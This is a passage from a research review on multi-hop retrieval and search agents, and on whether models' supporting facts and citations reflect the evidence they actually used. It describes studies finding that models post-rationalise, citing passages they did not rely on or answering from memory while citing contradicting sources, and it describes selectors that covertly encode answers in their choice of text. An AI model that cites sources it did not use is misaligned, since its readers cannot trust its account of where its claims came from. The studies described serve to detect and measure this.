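BM25 is not a general solution either. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below most of the single-vector models.

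In LIMIT's Mick Carter example, the query contains the word that identifies both documents, so one search with a better matching method can find them. The bridge question, however, doesn't name the pub, so even a retriever that matched the question perfectly to every page might have no basis for ranking The Queen Victoria above another pub. Multi-hop retrieval supplies the name but still depends on the quality of each search.

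### Search agents

Current search assistants can handle questions with many hops because the language model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Developers call such a system a search agent.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The questions come from OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark and typically describe something through several obscure clues. Human annotators checked which documents contained the evidence for each question, 6.1 on average.

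A single search on the whole question finds very little of this evidence. BM25 returned 1.2% of it in the first five results, and the best dense retriever returned 14.5%. Agents found much more by searching repeatedly. The first two rows below are from Chen and colleagues' tests with that dense retriever, and the last is from *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026).

| Agent | Searches per question | Evidence found | Questions answered correctly |
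|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with CORE | 16.8 | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Most of GPT-4.1's errors came from failed searches. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

CORE is software that manages an agent's searches. For each query it first retrieves 300 passages by comparing single vectors. It then re-ranks them with a model that keeps a separate vector for each token. If **h**ᵢ is the vector for a token in the query and **v**ⱼ the vector for a token in the passage, the passage's score is

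Σᵢ maxⱼ (**h**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)

A multi-vector model scores a passage by adding up the best match for each part of the query. Weller and colleagues found that one such model did much better than single-vector models on the LIMIT test, though it was still far from solving it. The agent receives only the most relevant snippet from each of about ten passages, and can ask for more of the surrounding text.

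The improvement since 2025 is partly due to a newer model, GPT-5.4, which answered 84.7% to 91.5% of the questions correctly with two older search programs. In addition, Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each document, which left out the answer for 13.5% of questions.

There is little evidence that agents answer these questions from parametric memory. Vuong and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for research tasks, answered 4.6% correctly without any search tools and 80.1% with CORE. They didn't report a closed-book score for GPT-5.4, which may remember more.

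The high scores on BrowseComp-Plus also depend on a small collection that was sure to contain the evidence. GPT-5.4 with CORE answered 51.3% of 232 questions correctly when it had to search 6 million Wikipedia articles, using about 42 searches per question. It answered 68.4% of 57 questions correctly with a collection of 553 million web documents. The questions differ between tests, and 57 is a small sample, so these figures don't isolate the effect of collection size. But when Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same and added millions of other documents, the share of the evidence that the best dense retriever returned in its first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%.

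Long chains also make an answer harder to check. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cited an average of 4.3 documents per question. About 83% of its citations pointed to documents that annotators had marked as evidence, but they covered only 62% of the evidence for each question, so someone who opened every cited page might still be unable to confirm one of the steps. Stated confidence was a better guide for some agents than for others. Calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1.

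*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks, most of which require a complete list. One task is to list all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. A response is fully correct only if it includes every right item and no wrong ones.

The best agent in January 2026, Gemini Deep Research, was fully correct on 66.1% of tasks. On another 10.3% it found every right item but added wrong ones, on about 14% it found only some of the right items, and on 10.0% it found none. GPT-5 Pro was fully correct on 65.2%. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, couldn't open it and gave up. In another, Gemini identified the right countries but ranked the countries wrongly because it estimated the freight figures it couldn't find.

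Citations make it easier to find wrong items in a list than missing ones. A reader can check the life expectancy of each country on the list, but to find a country that the agent left out, they would have to repeat much of the search.

### Confidence when the evidence is incomplete

An agent that stops retrieving too early may have evidence for only part of the chain. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, April 2026) reported that such partial evidence can make a model more confident in an unreliable answer.

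The main experiment used 160 three-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question with retrieved passages and with zero, one, two or three correct intermediate facts added to the prompt. In the Mick Carter example, such a fact would be the name of his pub.

Lathkar's measure, parametric hallucination confidence (PHC), compares how confident a model's answers sound on two groups of questions. The first group contains the questions on which a retrieval system that uses a graph of linked facts had scored higher than ordinary retrieval, and the second contains the rest. A program scores how confident each answer sounds, counting hedging phrases as less confident and names of people, places and other things as more confident. PHC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the first group sounds more confident than a randomly chosen answer from the second.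 At 0.5, confidence gives no information about which group an answer belongs to. Above 0.5, the model sounds more confident on the questions where ordinary retrieval did worse than the graph system.

| Correct facts added | PHC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar's explanation is that one confirmed fact makes the model more likely to fill in the rest of the chain from parametric memory, and that this stops once the model has all the facts. Without the retrieved passages, one fact had no such effect, and PHC was 0.534.

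However, PHC does not measure the rate of confident wrong answers. The groups stayed the same as Lathkar added facts, so an answer could become correct and still count as one that the graph system would improve. The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the score for no added facts.

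The pattern also varied across questions and models. Adding one fact lowered PHC from 0.682 to 0.676 on two-hop questions and from 0.672 to 0.649 on four-hop questions. Lathkar's proposed rule predicts a weaker rise for four hops, not a fall. A small Llama model showed no rise on the three-hop questions, and Claude Haiku's score peaked with two facts instead of one.

Lathkar also tried telling GPT-4o how many of the facts it had and asking it to express uncertainty about the rest. With one fact, its PHC was 0.538 with this instruction and 0.564 without it. Lathkar compares the 0.538 with Claude Sonnet's 0.656 rather than with GPT-4o's own score. A more direct test would mark each answer right or wrong at every stage and use the same model with and without the instruction.

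## Whether correct supporting facts explain the answer

Later tests showed that a system can often get both the answer and the supporting facts right on HotpotQA without combining the facts. Getting both right is therefore not enough to show that the system worked the answer out from the evidence.

### How HotpotQA scores answers and evidence

Yang and colleagues score answers by exact match and F1, as in SQuAD. They score supporting facts the same way, by comparing the sentences the system chose with those the crowd workers marked.

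A joint score multiplies the precision (P) and recall (R) of the answer by those of the facts:

P_joint = P_answer × P_facts

R_joint = R_answer × R_facts

Joint F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the joint precision and recall. Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the whole set of facts are right. On the distractor version of the test, Yang and colleagues' system had F1 scores of 59.0 for answers, 66.6 for facts and 41.4 jointly. It got both the answer and the facts exactly right for 12% of questions.

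For the earlier question about when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, workers might mark one sentence that names Thom Yorke as the singer and another that gives his date of birth. A system that gives the right date but shows the first sentence and an irrelevant one would get a joint F1 of 0.5, even though neither sentence contains the date. A system that confuses Yorke with the band's guitarist and shows the sentence with the guitarist's birthday would score 0, but a reader could spot the mistake immediately.

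The design of Yang and colleagues' system allows such mismatches. It turns the question and paragraphs into vectors, which feed two separate outputs. One picks the answer, and the other estimates the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact. Training on the supporting facts improved the shared vectors and raised answer F1 by about 2 points. But the system does not use its list of facts to choose the answer, so deleting the final fact classifier from the trained system would not change any answers.

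### Answering from one paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a Google language model, to process each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

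One example question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako Yokokala reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. Only the second of these, out of ten paragraphs in total, describes an animal, so a model looking for an animal's former name can find "pygmy chimpanzee" there without knowing which animal the reserve protects. It could separately recognise the paragraph about the reserve from the name in the question, and so get full marks for its evidence too.

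The model could often find the answer from its expected type alone. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

People could use these shortcuts too. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions after the researchers removed one of the two necessary paragraphs. They scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for a group that saw all the paragraphs. Min and colleagues describe this as solving over 80% of the questions, though F1 includes partial credit.

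They also examined 100 bridge questions to see why one paragraph was enough:

- Only 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained redundant information. For example, one asked who founded a particular company and added a description of the founder, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 were simple questions that never needed two steps.

The other 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

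Choosing distractors that fooled the model lowered its score to 46.8. After training on similar distractors, it recovered to 60.1.

### Testing for disconnected reasoning

Min and colleagues showed that shortcuts exist, but a model that can combine paragraphs might not take them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test for what they call disconnected reasoning, and it works on any model. A model's reasoning is disconnected when it handles supporting facts separately and never uses one to select or interpret another.

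In their example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. The supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A model could pick India because no other country in the text gains independence, and separately pick the only sentence that mentions the Cold War.

To detect this, the researchers run the model twice, each time removing one of the two facts. They keep the answer the model gave with more confidence and merge the two lists of facts. If the result is correct, the model didn't need to see the facts together. For questions with more than two facts, they try every way of splitting the facts into two groups, and a correct result from any split is enough.

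XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers, but by this test only 17.5 of those points depended on having both facts in view. A much simpler model had about as many points that depended on both facts, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from better shortcuts.

Supporting facts were even easier to find separately. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on texts with one of the facts missing, then merged its lists of supporting facts. The merged lists scored 91.2 F1 for identifying the right paragraphs and 75.7 for the right sentences. A high score for supporting facts is therefore weak evidence that a model connected them.

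The test can wrongly penalize a model that learned one of the facts in training. If the model learned that the Cold War began in 1947, it can use that date to identify India even when the text omits the date. The test would count this as disconnected reasoning, although the model did connect the facts. This is more likely with current models, which store much more information in their parameters.

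### MuSiQue

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these shortcuts while writing the questions for *MuSiQue*. They reasoned that if a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ, which shrinks as the chain grows. The probability r of finding the final answer without the earlier steps stays the same. At p = 0.9, a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better than following four steps (66%). Good multi-hop questions therefore need r to be well below pᵏ.

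The researchers built 24,814 questions of two to four hops by joining single-hop questions from existing datasets. The answer to one question had to be a name in the next. They then removed that name from the later question and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed this filter.

They also mixed the supporting paragraphs with paragraphs that had served as evidence for other questions, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. The table compares the result with HotpotQA, using F1 scores and equal amounts of training data.

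| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Answers from a single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Answers possible by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Supporting paragraphs found by disconnected reasoning | 93.0 | 63.4 |

Shortcuts still work on some MuSiQue questions. The best full model scored 49.8, only 12 points above what disconnected reasoning could achieve. A stricter version of the test pairs each question with a copy whose text lacks a necessary fact, and a model gets credit only if it correctly judges which of the two it can answer. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this stricter test.

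Keeping training and test material apart also mattered. When Trivedi and colleagues divided similar questions at random, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1.

### Shortcuts in current language models

The models in these tests were small by current standards, but *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that language models still often use shortcuts instead of the intermediate steps.

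Other evidence suggests that current models do use several documents. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested five language models on MuSiQue and another dataset, varying where the evidence appeared among 18 documents. Accuracy fell to the level expected for the piece of evidence in the least noticeable position. If one document had been enough, the position of the others should have mattered less. Models that reason at length before answering did as well with the extra documents as with only the correct ones.

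Some checks rule out only one kind of shortcut. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), the model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.7 and 32.1 on two measures with the documents, but only 6.1 and 9.6 with the question alone. It therefore needed the documents, but might not have needed all of them. *Omanic* (2026) provides a more direct check, with a reference answer for every step of its 967 four-hop questions, so researchers can see where a model goes wrong.

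Tests designed to block shortcuts can introduce new ones. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which a model must tell a complete chain of evidence from a broken one. In the Mick Carter example, a researcher could break the chain by changing the pub's name on the page that gives its address. A model that connected the two pages could detect the mismatch. But the new name might also look out of place on its own page, so a model could detect the change without using the other page.

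The predictability of a passage's wording was almost enough to pass the test. A program that measured only this, one passage at a time, ranked the original above the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 pairs made from HotpotQA. The 11 systems tested scored between 73.2% and 99.8%.

As a control, Han and colleagues changed the name consistently in both passages, which leaves the chain of reasoning intact. The systems responded to whether the names matched. But a program that only compared two names got the highest possible score on this measure, so the result does not show that the systems followed the chain. The study tested judgements about whether evidence is complete, and models may behave differently when they answer questions.

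### Measuring the link between answer and facts

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) noticed that HotpotQA systems sometimes used facts they did not show, and showed facts unrelated to their answers. In response, the researchers proposed two scores that need no reference answers in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*.

The fact-removal score, FaRM, measures how often an answer changes when facts disappear from the text:

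FaRM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Here c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change after removing up to k facts that the system presented as relevant, and c_irr(k) is the same share for facts it did not present. A score near 1 means that answers depend on the facts shown and little else. For an existing HotpotQA system, removing up to four facts gave a score of 0.771/(1 + 0.164), or about 0.66.

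The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer's words come from the facts shown:

LocA = I / (A + O)

I is the number of answers inside those facts, O is the number outside them, and A is the total. Answers taken from page titles count toward neither I nor O.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways to strengthen the link. Their "Select & Forget" system first chooses the relevant facts and then blanks out the rest before answering. The other method adds a penalty during training for mismatched answers and facts. These are the results, all multiplied by 100:

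| System | Answer F1 | Joint F1 | FaRM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 63.8 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Training penalty | 63.6 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Both methods | 60.6 | 49.0 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

The existing system has the highest joint F1 but the lowest FaRM and LocA, while the system with both methods has the reverse.

The researchers recruited 40 people to see which scores matter to users. Each person judged whether the answers to 25 questions were correct, using the facts from one of the first three systems or from HotpotQA's human annotations. Compared with the existing system, Select & Forget raised the share of correct judgements by about 9%, and the training penalty raised it by about 11%. People also accepted about 9% fewer wrong answers with Select & Forget and about 6% fewer with the training penalty.

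FaRM(4) and LocA ranked the three systems in the same order as users' success at avoiding wrong answers, but joint F1 did not. However, two rankings of three systems have a one in six chance of matching by luck. The systems also gave different answers, some of which may have been easier to judge. The study is therefore better evidence that clearer links between answers and facts can help readers than that these two scores reliably measure those links.

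LocA is also limited because the answer's words can appear in a fact that the system did not use. In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its supporting facts before its answer. The answer appeared in those facts 90.3% of the time, or 94.3% for an improved version. But the model could still see every passage when it wrote the answer, so we can't tell from these figures which passage it used.

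### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two more general tests look at the model's confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, included both in a set of benchmarks for models that show evidence. Sufficiency concerns whether the evidence alone yields the answer, and comprehensiveness whether removing the evidence changes it. If x is the whole input, r the evidence shown and a the model's answer, then

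sufficiency = P(a | x) − P(a | r)

comprehensiveness = P(a | x) − P(a | x without r)

Good evidence should have a sufficiency score near zero, because the model is about as confident with the evidence alone as with the full input. It should also have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence when the evidence is removed.

Both tests can mislead when evidence is redundant. Suppose passages A and B both say that the bridge in our imaginary town opened in 1931, and the system shows only A. The model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 with both passages and 0.94 with either one alone.

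- Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. This suggests that A did not matter, even if the model took the year from A, because B can replace it.
- Sufficiency is also 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. This suggests that A explains the answer, even if the model took the year from B.

Removing both passages would show whether the answer depended on at least one of them, but not which the model used. FaRM has the same weakness, and Schuff and colleagues say that it assumes no redundancy. Parametric memory causes similar problems, because even an irrelevant passage could appear sufficient if the model can already answer "1931" without it. Researchers can check for this by measuring the model's confidence with no passage.

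The tests can still reveal differences that comparison with human choices would miss. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of ranking words by importance, including attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words, and LIME, which repeatedly changes the input and measures the effect on the output. On a set of reading questions, attention's rankings matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME's did (0.244 against 0.208). But removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention's.

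*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depend on the model, so evidence that people consider correct may also score badly on both. Different measures can disagree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that explanations can do best on a test of how few words must be removed before the answer changes, and worst on sufficiency.

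### Systems that select evidence before answering

A system can make its answer depend on the evidence shown by selecting the evidence first and passing nothing else to the part that answers. DeYoung and colleagues treat such systems as faithful by construction. This design doesn't always reduce accuracy. On MuSiQue, a system that first chose a few of the 20 paragraphs scored 47.3, while one that read all 20 together scored 42.3.

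The guarantee holds only if the answering part gets no information from the rejected facts. Select & Forget computes its vectors from the whole text before blanking out those for rejected facts, so the remaining vectors may still carry information from the rejected facts. Removing up to four rejected facts changed 13.9% of its answers, though some may have changed because the system then selected different facts.

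Even with complete separation, a sufficiently powerful selector can make the prediction itself and pass it on through its choice of text, according to *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021). *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes an extreme case where the selector shows only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. The answering part can learn this code and always be right. In an example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the selector signals the label by showing a comma or a full stop.

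A reader would notice that a comma is not evidence, but other selections could look reasonable. Suppose the selector finds one passage that gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened and another that gives 1913. If it already favours 1931, it may pass on only the first. The answering part then relies entirely on that passage, which supports the answer. The reader cannot tell that the selector chose the passage to fit the answer, or that another passage gave a different year.

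Codes can develop when developers train both parts together and reward only correct answers. Training the parts separately removes the incentive to develop a code, but it requires people to mark the evidence used for training. Another safeguard is to require comprehensiveness, which means that the rejected text must no longer give the answer. This would rule out the comma code, because that code leaves the real evidence in the rejected text. It would also penalise a sound selection when the rejected text contains other evidence that is enough to give the answer.

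The problem still affects recent work. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) rejects versions of a model if the positions of the selected sentences differ too much between labels, because the model could be signalling the label by selecting the first or last word. This check would not detect a selector that favours passages agreeing with its answer. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that pre-trained language models have tended to select worse evidence in such systems than older, simpler networks.

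*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to select evidence after the model answers rather than before. The model first answers from the full text, and the system then adds evidence to a selection until the model gives the same answer from the selection alone. The selector therefore cannot decide the answer. The selected evidence is enough for the model to reach its answer, but the model may have relied on something else when it first answered.

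## Whether models use the documents they cite: intervention experiments

In many retrieval systems, the model reads all the retrieved passages and writes its answer and citations together, with no separate step for selecting evidence. It puts a marker such as "[2]" after a sentence, but nothing in this design ensures that the model used passage 2 to write that sentence. Researchers test whether it did by changing the passages or the model's internal state and observing the effect on the answer and the citation.

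### Corroborative and contributive attribution

"Attribution" can mean two relations between a source and a statement. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports the statement, and contributive if it helped cause the model to produce the statement.

Whether a source corroborates an answer doesn't depend on which model gave it. If two models give the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, the same sources corroborate both answers, but a source can contribute to one model's answer and not the other's. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data by comparing a model with one trained without the source. If the model trained without the source would answer only that the diameter is at least 3,000 kilometres, the source contributed to the original model's answer.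 If it would answer 3,475,000 metres, the source did not contribute, because that is the same answer in different units.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between corroborating and contributing sources to passages in a model's input. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false statement, a search for corroborating passages may find none. A search for contributing passages should find the misread passage, which would help someone correct the error.

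### The definition of a faithful citation

Citation faithfulness requires both relations. In the published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, also separate the words that carry a citation from the claim behind them. If an answer about the emperor penguin attaches a citation to the word "tallest", the statement s is that one word. The underlying claim c is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A citation from s to a document a is faithful if

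- a is one of the documents the system retrieved,
- a supports c, and
- a had a causal effect on c.

There is no single test for the causal condition, so Wallat and colleagues propose two criteria that are necessary but not sufficient for a citation to be faithful. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it another way, such as from a different document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

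They suspected that post-rationalisation sometimes works by matching words. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page about Berlin's nightlife, which contains the word but doesn't support the claim.

### Moving a citation with planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model uses the documents it cites by copying words from its answer into a passage unrelated to the claim. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They expected it to be more faithful than systems that look for citations only after finishing the answer.

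The model first answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a cited piece of its answer, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. For example, Command R+ correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing passages 1 and 2. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer with the same two citations, but also cited the Nixon passage.

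They tried this with three kinds of passage. The table leaves out cases where the new answer no longer contained the original statement.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Answers that kept the statement | Answers that cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
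| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The model cited up to 57% of the planted passages, though Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. Ordinary passages don't have the model's own words pasted into them, so the figure doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The test also can't show whether an answer came from memory. Command R+ may well have read Carl Weathers's name in passage 1. Its citation of the Nixon passage shows that a model can cite a passage just because the words match, wherever the answer came from. A model could also answer from memory, cite a passage that supports the claim, and pass the test.

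### A control without planted words

Editing a passage or adding a new one might change a model's citations even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control, in which the model receives the same passages without those words. The effect of planting is

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

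Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They told it to use only the passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted a sentence's longest sequence of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

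For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. Models might have cited random passages simply because they were present, but this happened in only 17 of 7,625 control cases across all the models in the study.

These are the effects for the base model, in percentage points:

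| Questions | Relevant but uncited passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The low rates on RAGTruth show that a result from one dataset may not describe a model's behaviour in general. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference matters.

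The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had chosen these passages because they were cited, so without the planted words the citation rate was 100%, counting citations anywhere in the answer. Planting lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would have looked like very frequent post-rationalisation without the control.

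When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked only at citations for the original statement, so citations attached to other claims don't explain their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. Planting puts the claim's words in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this could apply. The four words "Heath Ledger plays the" are an unfinished sentence and do not support a claim, but four words from another answer might state most of one.

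### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, the two studies got similar results for random passages, at 12% and 11%. But for relevant passages that the model had not cited, Wallat and colleagues found 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan found 14%.

The missing control is unlikely to explain this gap. The model had not cited these passages before, so if the models give the same answer to the same input, the control rate would be about zero in both studies.

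Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues discarded answers that no longer contained the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. If we restore the discarded cases and assume that none cited the planted passage, the 57% falls to 39% (273/702), and the 12% for random passages falls to 9% (116/1,344).

The citation format probably explains much of the rest. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, and cited about three on average, so it could add the planted passage to its list. Qwen had to replace its original citation with the new one. The models and the choice of planted words also differed, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

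### Rewarding correct answers

Developers train some search agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The agent searches and answers, a program compares the answer with a reference, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. If this training made citations more faithful, planted words should affect the agents less than they affect Qwen itself.

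The table shows the difference between each agent and the base model on relevant but uncited passages, in percentage points. A negative number means the agent followed the planted words less often.

| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

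No agent clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points but could have missed a smaller one.

Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward, which does not depend on citations. An agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward, so training does not encourage it to change how it cites. They suggest adding a penalty for following planted words.

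Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search for themselves, so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results might differ if the agents could search as their developers intended.

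### Replacing a value in the passages

Planting words tests what attracts a citation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changed the facts in the passages to find out where the answer came from. This procedure is close to Wallat and colleagues' condition about altering the cited information.

In one intervention experiment, researchers look for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, the researchers count the answer as coming from parametric memory.

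For example, they changed the passages about the first iPhone to say it was released in 1967. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. This answer is wrong, but it is faithful to the altered passages. When the passages gave 1866 as the founding date of the Seljuk Empire, the same model answered 1037, the original date, but still cited two passages.

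These are the shares of answers that came from memory on ASQA, a set of factual questions, after leaving out cases that the test could not decide:

| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

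The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models, though the middle three are close together. Size is not the only factor, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model nearest to it in size. The four models with 3 billion parameters or more attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as they did to answers from the passages, so the presence of a citation didn't help to distinguish the two.

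The rates also depend on how far the researchers move the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They treat the smallest change to the passage as the closest to a test of where an answer came from. Even with that change, a model may have read the passage, detected the wrong date and corrected it, and it might have relied on the same passage if the date had been right.

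In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false value and the true one, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. For example, it answered that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the year given in the altered passages, but added that the dates looked too high. The study counts such answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

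An early version of the test overstated the rates because it changed numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text, so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. The researchers found the error when people who judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of this problem. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

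Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included example answers, 12.6% of the time with four examples compared with 5.4% with none. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

These rates are not directly comparable with those from the planting tests, because the two tests measure different things: how easily a model cites the wrong passage (planting) and how often it keeps its answer when the passages contradict it (substitution).

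### What entailment checkers can detect

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, which estimates whether a claim follows from the cited passage. This estimate cannot show how the answering model produced the claim.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether such checkers could distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They measured the probability that a checker would rate a randomly chosen answer from memory as less supported than a randomly chosen answer from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did about as badly.

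They say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That may be true in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 answers from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited answers taken from the passages. A simple search for the number would have detected this difference, so a good support checker should have too.

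The experiment therefore shows that these checkers missed contradictions about numbers. Even a perfect checker couldn't detect post-rationalisation, because checking that a passage supports a claim doesn't reveal whether the model used the passage.

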